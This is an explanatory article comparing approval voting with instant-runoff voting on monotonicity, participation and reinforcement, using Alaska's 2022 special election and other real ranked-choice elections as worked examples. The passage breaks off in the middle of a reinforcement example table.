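# Approval Voting and Instant-Runoff Voting Compared on Monotonicity, Favorite Betrayal and Other Voting Criteria

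## How the two methods count votes and what a voting criterion tests

Approval voting and instant-runoff voting (IRV) are two methods for electing one winner from three or more candidates. Reformers propose both as replacements for plurality voting, in which each voter marks one name and the candidate with the most marks wins. Under plurality, two similar candidates can split their supporters' votes and let in a third whom most voters like less. Both methods are meant to fix this by collecting more information from each voter, but each collects a different kind. Social choice theorists, who study how groups turn individual preferences into a decision, compare the methods by testing each against conditions called criteria.

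### The two counting rules

Under approval voting, voters mark every candidate they approve of, and the candidate with the most marks wins. The ballot looks like a plurality ballot without the limit of one mark. With three candidates there are eight ways to fill it in, though marking all three has the same effect as marking none. Brams and Fishburn (1978), in *Approval Voting*, compared the method with other systems that do not ask voters for a ranking.

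Brams and Fishburn use New York's 1970 US Senate race as an example. The conservative James Buckley won with 39 percent of the vote, ahead of two more liberal candidates, Richard Ottinger with 37 percent and Charles Goodell with 24 percent. They cite an estimate that Goodell would have won under approval voting, with about 59 percent approval against about 55 percent for each rival, because supporters of both rivals would also have approved of him.

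Under IRV, which Americans usually call ranked-choice voting, voters rank the candidates. A candidate with a majority of first choices wins. Otherwise, the candidate with the fewest first choices is eliminated, and each ballot for that candidate moves to its next choice. The rounds continue until one candidate has a majority of the ballots still in the count. Once every candidate ranked on a ballot has been eliminated, the ballot is exhausted and no longer counts for anyone.

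### One election, counted

Alaska held its first statewide IRV election on August 16, 2022, to fill the US House seat of Don Young, who had died in office. The candidates were the Democrat Mary Peltola and two Republicans, Nick Begich and Sarah Palin. The state published the cast vote record, which is the file of individual ballots. Clelland (2023) tabulated 188,582 ballots from it in *Ranked Choice Voting and Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election*. Theorists call such a table a profile.

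| 1st choice | Peltola | Peltola | Peltola | Palin | Palin | Palin | Begich | Begich | Begich |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd choice | Begich | Palin | none | Begich | Peltola | none | Palin | Peltola | none |
| 3rd choice | Palin | Begich | none | Peltola | Begich | none | Peltola | Palin | none |
| Ballots | 47,407 | 4,645 | 23,747 | 34,049 | 3,652 | 21,272 | 27,053 | 15,467 | 11,290 |

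Other tabulations of the same file differ by a few ballots because Alaska's counting instructions leave some marks open to interpretation. Clelland's figures match the official result.

In the first round Peltola had 75,799 votes, Palin 58,973 and Begich 53,810. A majority required 94,292, so nobody won and Begich, in last place, was eliminated. Of the Begich ballots, 27,053 moved to Palin and 15,467 to Peltola, while 11,290 had no second choice and were exhausted. Peltola then won by 91,266 to 86,026, or 51.48 percent of the 177,292 ballots still in the count.

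The count never used the 89,753 second choices marked by Palin's and Peltola's own supporters, because both candidates were still in the race at the end. IRV uses a lower ranking only after every candidate ranked above it has been eliminated. Most of the method's failures, several of which occurred in this election, result from that rule.

The same rankings do not determine who would win under approval voting. Clelland assumed that the 56,309 voters who ranked one candidate would approve only that candidate. The other 132,273 would approve their first choice, might approve their second, and would not approve their last. On those assumptions, Begich could have received anywhere from 53,810 to 135,266 approvals, Palin from 58,973 to 90,671, and Peltola from 75,799 to 94,918, so any of the three could have won. Palin had the narrowest path, but she would have beaten Peltola by 86,026 to 75,799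 if the 27,053 voters who ranked Begich first, Palin second and Peltola third had approved both Republicans and everyone else had approved only their first choice.

Those outcomes are not equally likely. Suppose the same share *p* of every group with a second choice had approved it. Begich would have had 53,810 + 81,456*p* approvals and Peltola 75,799 + 19,119*p*, which puts Begich ahead once *p* passes about 35 percent. Clelland thought Peltola would probably still have won, because voters in earlier approval elections had approved few candidates. In the St. Louis primaries with exactly three candidates, the average was 1.1 or 1.2. Clelland puts the threshold for a Begich win at 1.36 approvals per ballot, but that figure applies only to voters who ranked all three candidates. Over all 188,582 ballots, the threshold is about 1.25, which is closer to the St. Louis averages.

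### What passing and failing mean

A voting criterion is a condition that a method must meet in every possible election, so proving that a method passes requires an argument that covers them all. For example, IRV never elects a candidate who would lose to each of the others one-on-one. Even if such a candidate reaches the final round, only one opponent remains, and the candidate loses to that opponent.

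Showing that a method fails takes one profile, and the profile can be imaginary. McCune and Wilson (2026), in *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?*, give an example with 19 voters:

| Voters | 6 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st choice | A | B | C | C |
| 2nd choice | B | C | A | B |
| 3rd choice | C | A | B | A |

IRV eliminates C, who has five first choices, and A then beats B by 10 to 9. Under the Borda count, an old method that gives two points for a first place and one for a second, the same ballots give B 23 points, C 18 and A 16. IRV has elected the candidate with the lowest Borda score, so it fails the criterion "never elect the Borda loser". It would still fail even if this never happened in a real election.

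McCune and Wilson calculated that the probability of this happening in a large three-candidate election is 1.78 percent if every profile is equally likely, and 2.81 percent if every voter picks a ranking at random. In a table of criteria, a pass guarantees that a method never violates the criterion, but a fail doesn't show how often violations occur. They might happen once in a thousand elections or every other year.

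### What the theorems of Arrow and of Gibbard and Satterthwaite rule out

Nobody can escape this by finding a method that passes everything. Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951 concerns procedures that take a ranking from each voter and return a ranking for the group. Arrow required that

- the procedure work for any combination of individual rankings;
- the result always be an ordering, perhaps with ties, and never a circle;
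- the group prefer *x* to *y* whenever every voter does;
- no single voter be a dictator, whose strict preferences the group always shares;
- the group's ordering of *x* and *y* depend only on how voters order those two.

The last condition is the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that no procedure meets all five conditions when there are more than two alternatives.

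Majority voting on pairs of candidates can produce a circular group preference. Suppose three voters rank the candidates ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet already knew this example. Arrow showed that the problem extends beyond this one method and that every way of fixing it violates another of the conditions.

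IRV works from rankings, so the theorem applies to it, and the condition it fails is independence. Whether that is a serious loss is debatable. In the 2000 US presidential election, independence would have required the group's ordering of George W. Bush and Al Gore to ignore what voters thought of Ralph Nader. The political theorist Gerry Mackie objected that Nader was on the ballot and, in any ordinary sense, relevant. The first condition is demanding too. Voters have single-peaked preferences if they all see the candidates along one line, such as left to right, and each voter likes candidates less the further they are from a favorite point in either direction. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with an odd number of such voters, majority comparisons never form a cycle.

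Arrow's theorem does not apply directly to approval voting, because it covers procedures that use rankings, and approval ballots use yes-or-no marks. Each candidate's approval total depends only on that candidate's marks, so removing a third candidate leaves the other totals unchanged, but only if voters would mark the remaining candidates the same way in the smaller field.

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, applies to any rule that picks a winner from rankings, gives each of three or more candidates some chance of winning, and does not simply follow one voter. Under any such rule, there are situations in which some voter gets a better result by submitting a false ranking. No such rule, including IRV, is therefore immune to strategic voting, but ranked methods can still be compared on which kinds of false ballot help the voter, how often they help, and how much the voter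 would need to know to use them.

Endriss points out in *Vote Manipulation in the Presence of Multiple Sincere Ballots* that the theorem assumes exactly one sincere ballot for each order of preference, whereas approval voting allows several. Endriss considers a last voter who knows how everyone else has voted. With three candidates, that voter always has a sincere ballot that does at least as well as any insincere one. With four candidates, this can fail in certain ties.

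The result holds, but it does not cover the choice among sincere ballots, which is where approval voters think tactically. The political scientist Richard Niemi complained in 1984 that "the existence of multiple sincere strategies almost begs voters to behave strategically".

### Why approval voting is hard to place in a table of criteria

A sincere approval ballot never approves one candidate while leaving out another whom the voter likes better. Consider an electorate of one, a voter who prefers A to B and B to C. Under IRV the sincere ranking is A, B, C, and A wins. Under approval voting the voter has three sincere ballots:

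| Candidates marked | Result |
|---|---|
| A | A wins |
| A and B | A and B tie |
| A, B and C | all three tie |

One mild criterion is that a candidate whom every voter likes best must win. If the only voter in an election likes A best but marks both A and B, the two tie, and a coin toss may elect B. Approval voting passes a ballot-level test of the criterion, which considers only the marks as cast, because the ballot shows no preference between A and B. It fails a preference-level test, which uses the ranking the voter has in mind, even though the voter, ballot and counting rule are the same.

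The same thing happens on a larger scale in Alaska, where one set of rankings allows three possible approval winners. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* treats rankings and approvals as related aspects of a voter's opinion, neither of which can be derived from the other. Theorists have long disagreed about whether approval voting's ability to produce different winners from the same rankings is a strength. Brams, Fishburn and Samuel Merrill debated this in print with Donald Saari and Jill Van Newenhizen in 1988.

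Two tables can therefore give opposite verdicts on approval voting and both be correct, so a verdict means little unless it states whether the criterion was tested on ballots or on voters' preferences. Testing ballots has the advantage that election officials can check them, whereas they cannot check what voters think. But a ballot-level comparison with IRV favors approval voting, because an approval ballot discards much of the information that would expose a failure, while a ranked ballot preserves it.

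The two tests agree when all voters have dichotomous preferences, meaning that each voter divides the candidates into an acceptable and an unacceptable group and is indifferent within each. Brams and Fishburn proved that such a voter has exactly one admissible approval ballot. A ballot is admissible if no other ballot does at least as well whatever the other voters do and better in some case. Voters with three or more levels of preference have more than one admissible ballot. For example, someone who strictly ranks three candidates has two, one marking the favorite and one marking the top two. Brams and Fishburn also proved that if everyone has dichotomous preferences and casts an admissible ballot, the winner is a candidate whom no rival would beat one against one. Approval voting is the only unranked single-ballot method with that property.

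These theorems are strong, but they apply to a special electorate. In Alaska, 70 percent of voters ranked all three candidates, which suggests that most voters did more than sort candidates into acceptable and unacceptable. The figure is only a rough guide. The form did not allow ties for first place, so some voters may have ranked one candidate above another they liked equally. Some who ranked only one candidate may also have had a second preference that they left off.

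### Three ways to estimate how often failures occur

Some estimates come from random-preference models. In impartial culture, each voter independently picks one of the six possible rankings of three candidates, all equally likely. In impartial anonymous culture, every profile of a given size is equally likely. Both models allow exact calculation but don't resemble real electorates. With many voters, impartial culture produces almost perfect ties, when odd results are most likely, so McCune and Wilson treat it as a "worst-case" environment.

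Spatial models represent the political positions of voters and candidates as points on a line or a plane, and each voter ranks the candidates from nearest to farthest. McCune and Wilson simulate elections with 4,001 voters whose opinions form either a single cluster or two opposed camps. In some runs, each voter has a 35 percent chance of ranking only one candidate, which is about the American rate.

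The choice of model can determine the answer in advance. According to McCune and Wilson, the probability that IRV elects the candidate with the most last-place rankings is about 7.2 percent under impartial culture and 6.4 percent under impartial anonymous culture. This cannot happen in a model that places the voters and three candidates on a line and has every voter rank all three. No voter ranks the middle candidate last, so a majority must rank one of the outer two last, and that candidate would lose a final round against either opponent.

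A one-dimensional model can also raise an estimate. Earlier work had suggested that a group of voters can rarely get a winner it prefers by staying home. In *The No-show Paradox in Single Transferable Vote under One-dimensional Preferences*, Mohsin (2026) found that the single transferable vote, which is IRV when there is one seat to fill, is highly vulnerable to this paradox when preferences lie along one dimension, and more so as the number of candidates grows.

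Real ballots avoid such assumptions. With a cast vote record, a researcher can recount an election with some ballots altered or removed and see whether the winner changes. But these files record how people voted under IRV, with incomplete rankings and perhaps some tactical voting, and they can test only methods that use rankings. Approval ballots do not show which of two approved candidates a voter preferred, so estimates of approval voting's preference-level failures must rely on surveys or on assumptions like Clelland's about where voters set their approval cutoff. Because approval voting's failure rates are mostly modeled, while IRV's have been measured, it is easy to mistake a lack of data for a good record.

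### The collections of real ballots

Much of the American evidence on IRV comes from a database of 182 single-winner elections that Graham-Squire and McCune (2023) compiled in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*. They drew on election offices and an archive run by FairVote, a group that campaigns for IRV. The database covers 24 jurisdictions, but two thirds of the elections were in New York (41), San Francisco (32), Minneapolis (26) and Oakland (21). All 182 are political elections in which no candidate had a majority of first choices, because the failures under study can occur only when the count goes past the first round.

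That restriction raises the failure rates. Eight of the 182 elections (4.4 percent) showed some failure other than a winner who lacked a majority of all votes cast. Graham-Squire and McCune estimate that at least 100 more American IRV elections ended in the first round. Adding 100 elections to the total lowers the rate to below 3 percent.

Some failures can be detected with a simple tally, such as when the winner would have lost to a rival one against one. Others, such as monotonicity failures, require a search. A monotonicity failure occurs when raising the winner on some ballots makes that candidate lose, so the program has to find a set of ballots whose alteration changes the order of elimination to produce that result. No known formula identifies every such case outside three-candidate races with complete rankings. The program has a good record, having found 21 previously undocumented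 monotonicity failures in Scottish local elections, but it can miss some, so its counts for failures of this type are minimums.

Spoilers are losing candidates whose presence changes who wins. In a crowded race, there can be too many groups of losers to test the effect of removing each one. The 2013 Minneapolis mayoral race had 35 candidates, which makes billions of possible groups. In the crowded races, Graham-Squire and McCune tested single candidates and pairs. When there were more than twelve candidates, they also ran the count until ten remained and tested again.

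Later studies used larger collections of elections. Fox and Bruyns (2025), in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, used 421 American elections from 2004 to 2023. McCune and Wilson used 401 American elections, 325 from Australia and 1,128 from Scotland. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, used 538 American elections, 510 of them for public office between 2004 and 2024, along with 1,070 Scottish and 328 Australian ones. These collections share many of the same files, so agreement between their results is weaker confirmation than it would be if the data were independent.

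The Scottish ballots need care because most of those elections fill three or four seats at once and parties often run several candidates. McCune and Wilson made one version of the data that keeps a single candidate per party, to bring it closer to a single-winner race. *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (2025) proposes two numerical measures in place of pass-or-fail verdicts, computes them separately for each profile, and applies them to more than 1,000 of these elections.

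The new collections also show that real electorates seldom produce the circular majorities behind Arrow's theorem. Todd and Volić found a candidate who beat every rival head-to-head in all but two of the 538 American elections, in 1,056 of the 1,070 Scottish ones and in every Australian one. They found a head-to-head winner in 74 percent of 22,309 polls from a free internet voting service, many of which had only a few dozen ballots and a long list of options.

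## Monotonicity and how gaining votes can lose an IRV election

Monotonicity is the criterion that voters should not cause a candidate to lose by giving that candidate more support on their ballots. A method can fail it in two ways. In an upward failure, the winner would have lost if some voters had ranked that candidate higher without changing the order of the others. In a downward failure, a loser would have won if some voters had ranked that candidate lower, again without changing the order of the others.

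Approval voting satisfies monotonicity. Adding an approval for the winner or removing one from a loser changes only that candidate's total, so the winner stays ahead.

That proof applies to ballots. Approval voting can still fail a monotonicity test based on preferences, because voters can also change how many candidates they approve. Suppose a voter ranks four candidates B, C, A, D and approves the first three. If the voter later moves A up to second place but approves only B, A has risen in the voter's ranking but lost an approval. This behavior is possible but odd, since liking A more is no reason to stop approving A, and IRV can fail monotonicity without it.

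### Alaska 2022: a winner who could have lost by gaining votes

Under IRV, first choices determine who drops out. When a winner gains first choices from the runner-up, the runner-up may fall to last place and drop out. The winner then faces the third candidate in the final round, and that candidate may be a stronger opponent than the runner-up.

In Alaska's August 2022 election, Begich finished last, 5,163 votes behind Palin, and Peltola went on to beat Palin. Peltola would have lost to Begich head-to-head, by 87,859 votes to 79,451 according to Clelland's table. Begich's total combines 53,810 first choices with 34,049 ballots that ranked Palin first and Begich second. Peltola's combines 75,799 first choices with 3,652 ballots that ranked Palin first and Peltola second. The other 21,272 Palin voters ranked nobody else, so their ballots would not have counted in that contest.

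In *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*, Graham-Squire and McCune (2022) imagined that 6,000 of those Palin-only voters had instead ranked Peltola first and Palin second. The table shows the results of that switch, a smaller one and a larger one.

| Palin-only voters who switch | Peltola | Palin | Begich | Drops out | Final round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75,799 | 58,973 | 53,810 | Begich | Peltola 91,266, Palin 86,026 |
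| 5,000 | 80,799 | 53,973 | 53,810 | Begich | Peltola 96,266, Palin 81,026 |
| 6,000 | 81,799 | 52,973 | 53,810 | Palin | Begich 87,859, Peltola 85,451 |
| 9,000 | 84,799 | 49,973 | 53,810 | Palin | Peltola 88,451, Begich 87,859 |

With 6,000 more first choices, Peltola loses. This failure happens only if between 5,164 and 8,407 voters switch, because Palin must be eliminated first and Begich must then beat Peltola. If *x* voters switch, Palin is eliminated only if 58,973 − *x* is less than 53,810, so *x* must be at least 5,164. Each switch also gives Peltola one more vote against Begich without taking any from Begich. Begich therefore wins only if 79,451 + *x* is less than 87,859, so *x* can be at most 8,407.

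The failure also depends on which Palin voters switch to Peltola. Those who ranked Begich second could not have caused it on their own, because each switch would have taken a vote from Begich and given one to Peltola in the matchup between them. After 4,204 such switches, Begich's lead over Peltola would have been gone, and Palin would not yet have fallen to last place. Palin voters who ranked Peltola second would have made the failure easier to produce, because their ballots count for Peltola against Begich whether or not they switch, but there were only 3,652 of them.

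### San Francisco 2020: a loser who needed fewer votes

The downward version occurred in the 2020 race for the District 7 seat on San Francisco's Board of Supervisors. After four of the seven candidates had been eliminated, Joel Engardio had 14,119 votes, Myrna Melgar 11,652 and Vilaska Nguyen 10,855. Nguyen was eliminated next, and Melgar beat Engardio by 18,561 to 16,370.

If Melgar had been eliminated first, Engardio would have beaten Nguyen by 18,169 to 16,563. Graham-Squire and McCune found that some of Engardio's supporters could have caused this. Suppose 800 voters who ranked Engardio first, Nguyen second and Melgar third had put Nguyen first and Engardio second. Nguyen would have had 11,655 votes, three more than Melgar. Melgar would have been eliminated, and Engardio would have beaten Nguyen by 17,369 to 17,363.

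The margins in that example are tiny because the reversal works only if 798 to 802 ballots move from Engardio to Nguyen. Nguyen needs at least 798 extra votes to pass Melgar, but each ballot moved cuts Engardio's 1,606-vote lead over Nguyen by two, so 803 moves produce a tie. In Alaska, the reversal works for any of 3,244 different numbers of ballots.

### Why close three-way races are vulnerable

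For three candidates and complete rankings, theorists know exactly which elections are vulnerable to monotonicity failures. Lepelley and co-authors worked on the conditions first, and Morton (2025), in *The Australian Vote*, derives a full set from their approach. Ties aside, his conditions for an upward failure are that the candidate who finishes last in the first round has more than a quarter of the first choices and would beat the winner head-to-head.

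The second fact is necessary because the winner has to lose to somebody. The first is necessary because the winner would otherwise have a majority. Suppose the last-placed candidate has a quarter of the first choices or less. If the runner-up falls behind that candidate, the two together hold less than half, so the winner holds more than half and wins in the first round. *Closeness matters* (Miller 2017) and *Frequency of monotonicity failure under Instant Runoff Voting* (Ornstein and Norman 2014) also discuss this one-quarter threshold. Begich was above it, with 28.5 percent of first choices.

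A downward failure requires a winner with between a quarter and a third of the first choices and a runner-up with more than a third. The runner-up must be able to give the third candidate enough votes to pass the winner and still beat that candidate. In San Francisco, Melgar, the winner, had 31.8 percent of the final three-way vote, and Engardio, the runner-up, had 38.5 percent. The last-placed candidate must have more than a sixth, a slightly lower minimum than in an upward failure.

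These conditions explain why the failure occurs in close three-way races. A small shift in votes can change who drops out when all three candidates are nearly level, but not when the third is weak. In a 2017 council by-election in Perth City South, Scotland, the last three candidates were Leitch with 1,883 votes, Coates with 1,762 and Barrett with 1,733. Barrett dropped out and Coates won. McCune and Graham-Squire (2023) showed in *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections* that if 151 people who had voted only for Leitch had put Coates first, Leitch would have dropped out and Coates would have lost to Barrett.

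One election can also be vulnerable in both directions. Morton proves that, with three candidates and complete rankings, this happens only when each candidate would lose head-to-head to one of the others. The 2021 race in Ward 2 of Minneapolis fits this pattern, although many of its ballots were incomplete. Worlobah won but would have lost if 456 voters who ranked Arab first and Worlobah second had swapped the two. Arab lost but would have won if 80 voters who ranked Arab first and Gordon second had swapped those two.

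### How often the failure occurs

In their database of 182 American races without a first-round majority, Graham-Squire and McCune found three upward failures (1.6 percent): Burlington in 2009, Minneapolis in 2021 and Alaska in 2022. They also found two downward failures (1.1 percent), in San Francisco in 2020 and Minneapolis in 2021. A newer list adds the 2022 race for school director in Oakland's District 4, which was vulnerable to both. McCune and Graham-Squire give the updated American rates as 2.2 percent upward and 1.6 percent downward; there are so few cases that one more election raised the upward rate by a third.

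McCune and Graham-Squire also searched 1,079 Scottish elections and found 23 upward and 17 downward failures. These counts overstate the evidence about IRV, because only 30 of the elections filled a single seat, and only one of those, the Perth by-election, showed a failure. In elections for several seats, votes that a winner does not need also transfer to other candidates, so failures can arise in ways that are impossible under IRV.

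Models give a much wider range of estimates. Lepelley and co-authors used a model in which every profile is equally likely. Morton treated all possible combinations of the candidates' first-choice shares as equally likely, so some candidate has an outright majority three times in four. Ornstein and Norman used a spatial model, which *Comments on Ornstein and Norman* (Nagel 2013) describes as having two issue dimensions, four different distributions of voters, and three candidates who adapt their positions.

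| Source | Elections | Upward failures |
|---|---|---|
| Graham-Squire and McCune | 182 American races without a first-round majority | 1.6% |
| McCune and Graham-Squire | American races, updated count | 2.2% |
| McCune and Graham-Squire | 1,079 Scottish elections, mostly for several seats | 2.1% |
| Morton | Model with frequent first-round majorities | 2.1% |
| Lepelley and co-authors | Model with all profiles equally likely | 4.5% |
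| Ornstein and Norman | Spatial model, lowest and highest results | 0.7% to 51% |

Morton's 2.1 percent is close to the American figures but has a different denominator. It covers all elections in the model, including the three quarters in which a candidate wins outright and no failure is possible. Among the rest, the upward failure rate is about 8.4 percent. This is the comparable figure, because the American races all lacked a majority, and it is four or five times as high as theirs.

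Most of the gap exists because real elections seldom have three strong candidates. Miller also studied English general elections from 1992 to 2010. McCune and Graham-Squire report that Miller found an upward failure was possible in 1.4 percent of all races but in 33 percent of the extremely close ones. Since upward failures need a close three-way race, these figures imply that only about 4 percent of the races were that close. An earlier count of real IRV elections shows the same effect. It found one failure in 135 elections, which is one in the 37 that went past the first round and one in the 13 competitive three-candidate races.

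Random models, by contrast, often produce close three-way races. McCune and Wilson (2024), in *The Negative Participation Paradox in Three-Candidate Instant Runoff Elections*, note that such models tend to give upper limits. For example, when every profile is equally likely, 6.25 percent of three-candidate elections have no candidate who beats both others head-to-head, far more than in the real collections. Ornstein and Norman's 51 percent likewise applies to nearly tied three-way races.

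The counts from real elections are probably a little low because the search programs can miss failures. McCune and Graham-Squire also suspect that incomplete ballots hide some downward failures, since a voter who ranks only one candidate leaves little room to move that candidate down. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a fourfold gap.

The low rates come from American cities' use of IRV so far, mostly in races with one or two strong candidates. They may rise if IRV changes who competes. Morton, who defends the method, sees it as an advantage that small parties can build support over several elections until they are competitive. If that happens often, more races will have three candidates above a quarter of the vote, and Miller calls the problem "very substantial" when three candidates closely contest an election.

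### Whether the failure matters

FairVote's *Monotonicity and IRV* is the fullest statement of the case that it hardly matters. It uses an example with 100 voters:

| Voters | 39 | 35 | 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st choice | Andrea | Belinda | Cynthia |
| 2nd choice | Belinda | Cynthia | Andrea |

Cynthia drops out first, and Andrea beats Belinda by 65 votes to 35. If ten of Belinda's voters put Andrea first instead, Belinda drops out with 25 votes, and Cynthia beats Andrea by 51 to 49. FairVote argues that Andrea lost because Belinda's lost votes changed whom Andrea met in the final round, not because Andrea gained votes. Cynthia would also have won if the ten voters had stayed home.

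FairVote's account of the mechanism is correct, but it doesn't show that IRV avoids the failure. New voters who rank the winner first can never make the winner lose under IRV. In Alaska, too, Begich would have won if 5,164 Palin-only voters had not voted. But monotonicity is about voters who change their minds, and a voter who moves Andrea into first place has to move someone else out of it. A campaign that wins over a rival's supporters causes both changes at once.

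FairVote also calls the example unrealistic because Belinda's ten voters jump over their second choice to support their last. That criticism is fair, but a monotonicity failure doesn't require such a jump. In Minneapolis, the voters who could have defeated Worlobah already ranked Worlobah second and only had to swap their top two choices. According to the published ballot table, Worlobah would have lost if anywhere from 437 to all 756 of them had done so.

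FairVote's strongest argument is that voters would struggle to exploit the failure strategically. A candidate's supporters would have to give their first choices to a weak rival in the hope that their favorite would face that rival in the final round. They would need reliable information about how everyone else planned to rank the candidates, and if too many joined in, they could eliminate their own favorite. Graham-Squire and McCune agree that trying this would be "an absurd strategy". In San Francisco, for example, Engardio's supporters would have had to move between 798 and 802 ballots, with more than 36,000 still in the count.

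Fox and Bruyns accept that voters are unlikely to plan a monotonicity failure but argue that one can happen without planning. Debates, endorsements, negative advertisements and scandals move voters in every campaign, and a shift of the right size changes who is eliminated. They add that a downward failure may have happened in Alaska. If 6,000 people who had meant to rank Peltola first and Palin second decided in the last week to vote only for Palin, then Begich had been on course to win, and losing those votes made Peltola the winner.

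There is no evidence that this happened, and the ballots could not provide any because they record only how people finally voted. This limitation also weakens FairVote's point that there is no evidence of the failure ever playing a role in an IRV election. Fox and Bruyns's scenario also requires that the other voters not change their votes, or that their changes cancel out. Their point about unplanned shifts is still a good answer to the strategy argument, though it is stronger for some elections than others. The Alaska reversal needed between 2.7 and 4.5 percent of voters to change their minds, which a campaign can plausibly achieve. The San Francisco reversal needed a shift within a five-ballot range, which a campaign would produce only by luck.

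It is harder to identify who is harmed by an upward failure than by a downward one. McCune and Graham-Squire point out that an upward failure does not hurt the winner, who benefited from having fewer supporters. If it harmed anyone in Alaska, it was Begich, who could have won by persuading several thousand Palin voters to support Peltola. The downward failure clearly harmed Engardio, who lost an election he would have won with 800 fewer first choices.

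FairVote also argues that methods that pass monotonicity tend to fail criteria it considers more important, above all later-no-harm, which requires that supporting a second candidate never hurt a voter's favorite. Douglas Woodall proved that some such conflicts are unavoidable, so the importance of monotonicity depends partly on what a method must give up to satisfy it.

Morton defends IRV by blaming the electorate. He shows that in every vulnerable three-candidate election, either majority preferences form a cycle, so that every candidate would lose to another head-to-head, or the candidate who would beat both rivals head-to-head has less than a third of the first choices. He argues that the second case is still close to a cycle, because changing some lower rankings that IRV never counted would create one. That does not describe Alaska well. Creating a cycle there without changing anyone's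 first choice would have required at least 18,800 of the Peltola voters who ranked Begich second and Palin third, about 40 percent of them, to reverse the two. Minneapolis did have a cycle. A cycle makes the choice of winner debatable, but it does not force a counting rule to turn a gain in support into a defeat, since approval voting and the Borda count never do so.

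## Participation and reinforcement, or staying home and merging districts

Monotonicity concerns changes to voters' ballots, while the related criteria of participation and reinforcement concern who votes and how ballots are grouped. Participation requires that casting a sincere ballot never give a voter a worse result than staying home. Theorists call a violation a no-show paradox. Reinforcement requires that a candidate who wins in each of two separate groups of voters also win when their ballots are counted together. Approval voting passes both criteria, and IRV fails both.

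### Why approval voting passes

A voter who casts a sincere approval ballot likes every approved candidate at least as much as every unapproved one. Suppose W would win without this ballot. If the voter approves W, then W gains a vote, no rival gains more than one, and W still wins. If the voter does not approve W, only a candidate the voter approves can replace W as the winner, and the voter likes that candidate at least as much as W. Casting the ballot therefore never gives the voter a worse result.

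The same holds for groups. Suppose everyone in a group prefers B to A. Any sincere ballot in the group that marks A also marks B, so the group gives B at least as many votes as A. If A wins with the group's votes, taking them away cannot put B ahead.

This proof uses the preferences voters have in mind, so approval voting passes at the preference level as well as the ballot level. The guarantee only compares voting with staying home, so a voter who approved two candidates may still wish afterwards to have approved only one.

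Approval voting satisfies reinforcement because approvals are added across districts. If X has more approvals than Y in both the north and the south, X has more in total. This proof assumes that people would mark the same ballots in separate district elections as in a combined one.

### The Alaska voters who should have stayed home

In Alaska's August 2022 election, 34,049 people ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola last. Peltola won. Graham-Squire and McCune pointed out that if 6,000 of these voters had stayed home, the winner would have been Begich, whom they preferred to Peltola.

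| Palin-Begich-Peltola voters who stay home | Peltola | Palin | Begich | Drops out | Final round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75,799 | 58,973 | 53,810 | Begich | Peltola 91,266, Palin 86,026 |
| 5,000 | 75,799 | 53,973 | 53,810 | Begich | Peltola 91,266, Palin 81,026 |
| 6,000 | 75,799 | 52,973 | 53,810 | Palin | Begich 81,859, Peltola 79,451 |
| 9,000 | 75,799 | 49,973 | 53,810 | Palin | Peltola 79,451, Begich 78,859 |

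Each absence cuts Palin's lead over Begich and Begich's head-to-head lead over Peltola by one vote, just as each switch did in the monotonicity example, so the range is the same. On Clelland's totals, the paradox occurs if between 5,164 and 8,407 of these voters (15 to 25 percent) stay home. Their ballots hurt Begich, their second choice, because IRV counted only their first choice, which kept Palin ahead of him.

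Although the paradox needs thousands of absences, a single voter's absence can decide the result. If exactly 5,163 of these voters had stayed home, Palin and Begich would have tied for last place. One more voter with the same ranking could then have made Begich the winner by staying home too.

Begich would also have won if enough of the people who ranked only Palin had stayed home, but that does not count as a no-show paradox because their ballots show no preference between Begich and Peltola. Some of them probably had a preference, so a search of the ballots can miss voters who hurt themselves by turning out.

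Nobody would plan a mass abstention of the right size, but campaigns spend heavily on turnout, so Fox and Bruyns's argument about unplanned monotonicity failures applies here too. A turnout drive that brought 6,000 more Republicans with this ranking to the polls could have elected the Democrat.

### How rare the paradox is

Graham-Squire and McCune found a no-show paradox in only one of their 182 American elections without a first-round majority (0.5 percent), the Alaska election. The older count of 135 IRV elections, which McCune and Graham-Squire cite, included none. The 2017 Perth City South by-election in Scotland is a second case of the paradox.

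The paradox is rare because it requires an unusual combination of margins. With three candidates, the last-placed candidate must beat the winner head-to-head by more votes than the number of first choices by which that candidate trails the runner-up. Burlington's 2009 mayoral election came close. Montroll finished last but would have beaten the winner, Kiss, by 590 votes, while trailing the runner-up, Wright, by 743 first choices. If enough Wright supporters had stayed home to save Montroll from elimination, he would have lost too many second choices to beat Kiss.

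The paradox can appear common in simulations. In Mohsin's one-dimensional models, some group would have gained by staying home in as many as 95 percent of elections with nine candidates. Most of these gains would have gone to voters near the ends of the political spectrum. By voting, a far-left bloc can keep its favorite in the race while a more moderate left-wing candidate is eliminated, so that someone further right wins.

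The 95 percent figure comes from models in which every candidate has the same expected share of first choices. The order of elimination is then close to random, and a few absences can change it. The electorates also seem to have been very small, since a single abstention changed the winner in up to 8 percent of cases in one five-candidate test. Mohsin's results show a risk in crowded, evenly matched races, but they are not an estimate for American elections.

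People who stayed home may also have avoided a worse result by doing so. McCune and Wilson examined 361 real elections and found 12 (3.3 percent) in which extra ballots ranking a loser last would have made that loser win. All 12 were among the 26 races in which the IRV winner did not have the most first-choice votes among the last three candidates.

Some of these cases are unlikely. In Ward 8 of Minneapolis in 2023, the reversal needed at least 2,924 new voters in a race with 7,899. But 38 would have been enough in the 2022 election for Oakland's District 4 school director, where Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick after Pecolia Manigo was eliminated. If between 38 and 598 more people had voted and ranked Manigo first, Hutchinson second and Resnick last, Hutchinson would have been eliminated instead, and those voters would have gotten their last choice rather than their second.

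### Why IRV fails reinforcement

IRV can eliminate candidates in a different order in each part of an electorate. The following example has 29 voters:

| Ballots | North | South | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 5 | 5 | 10 |
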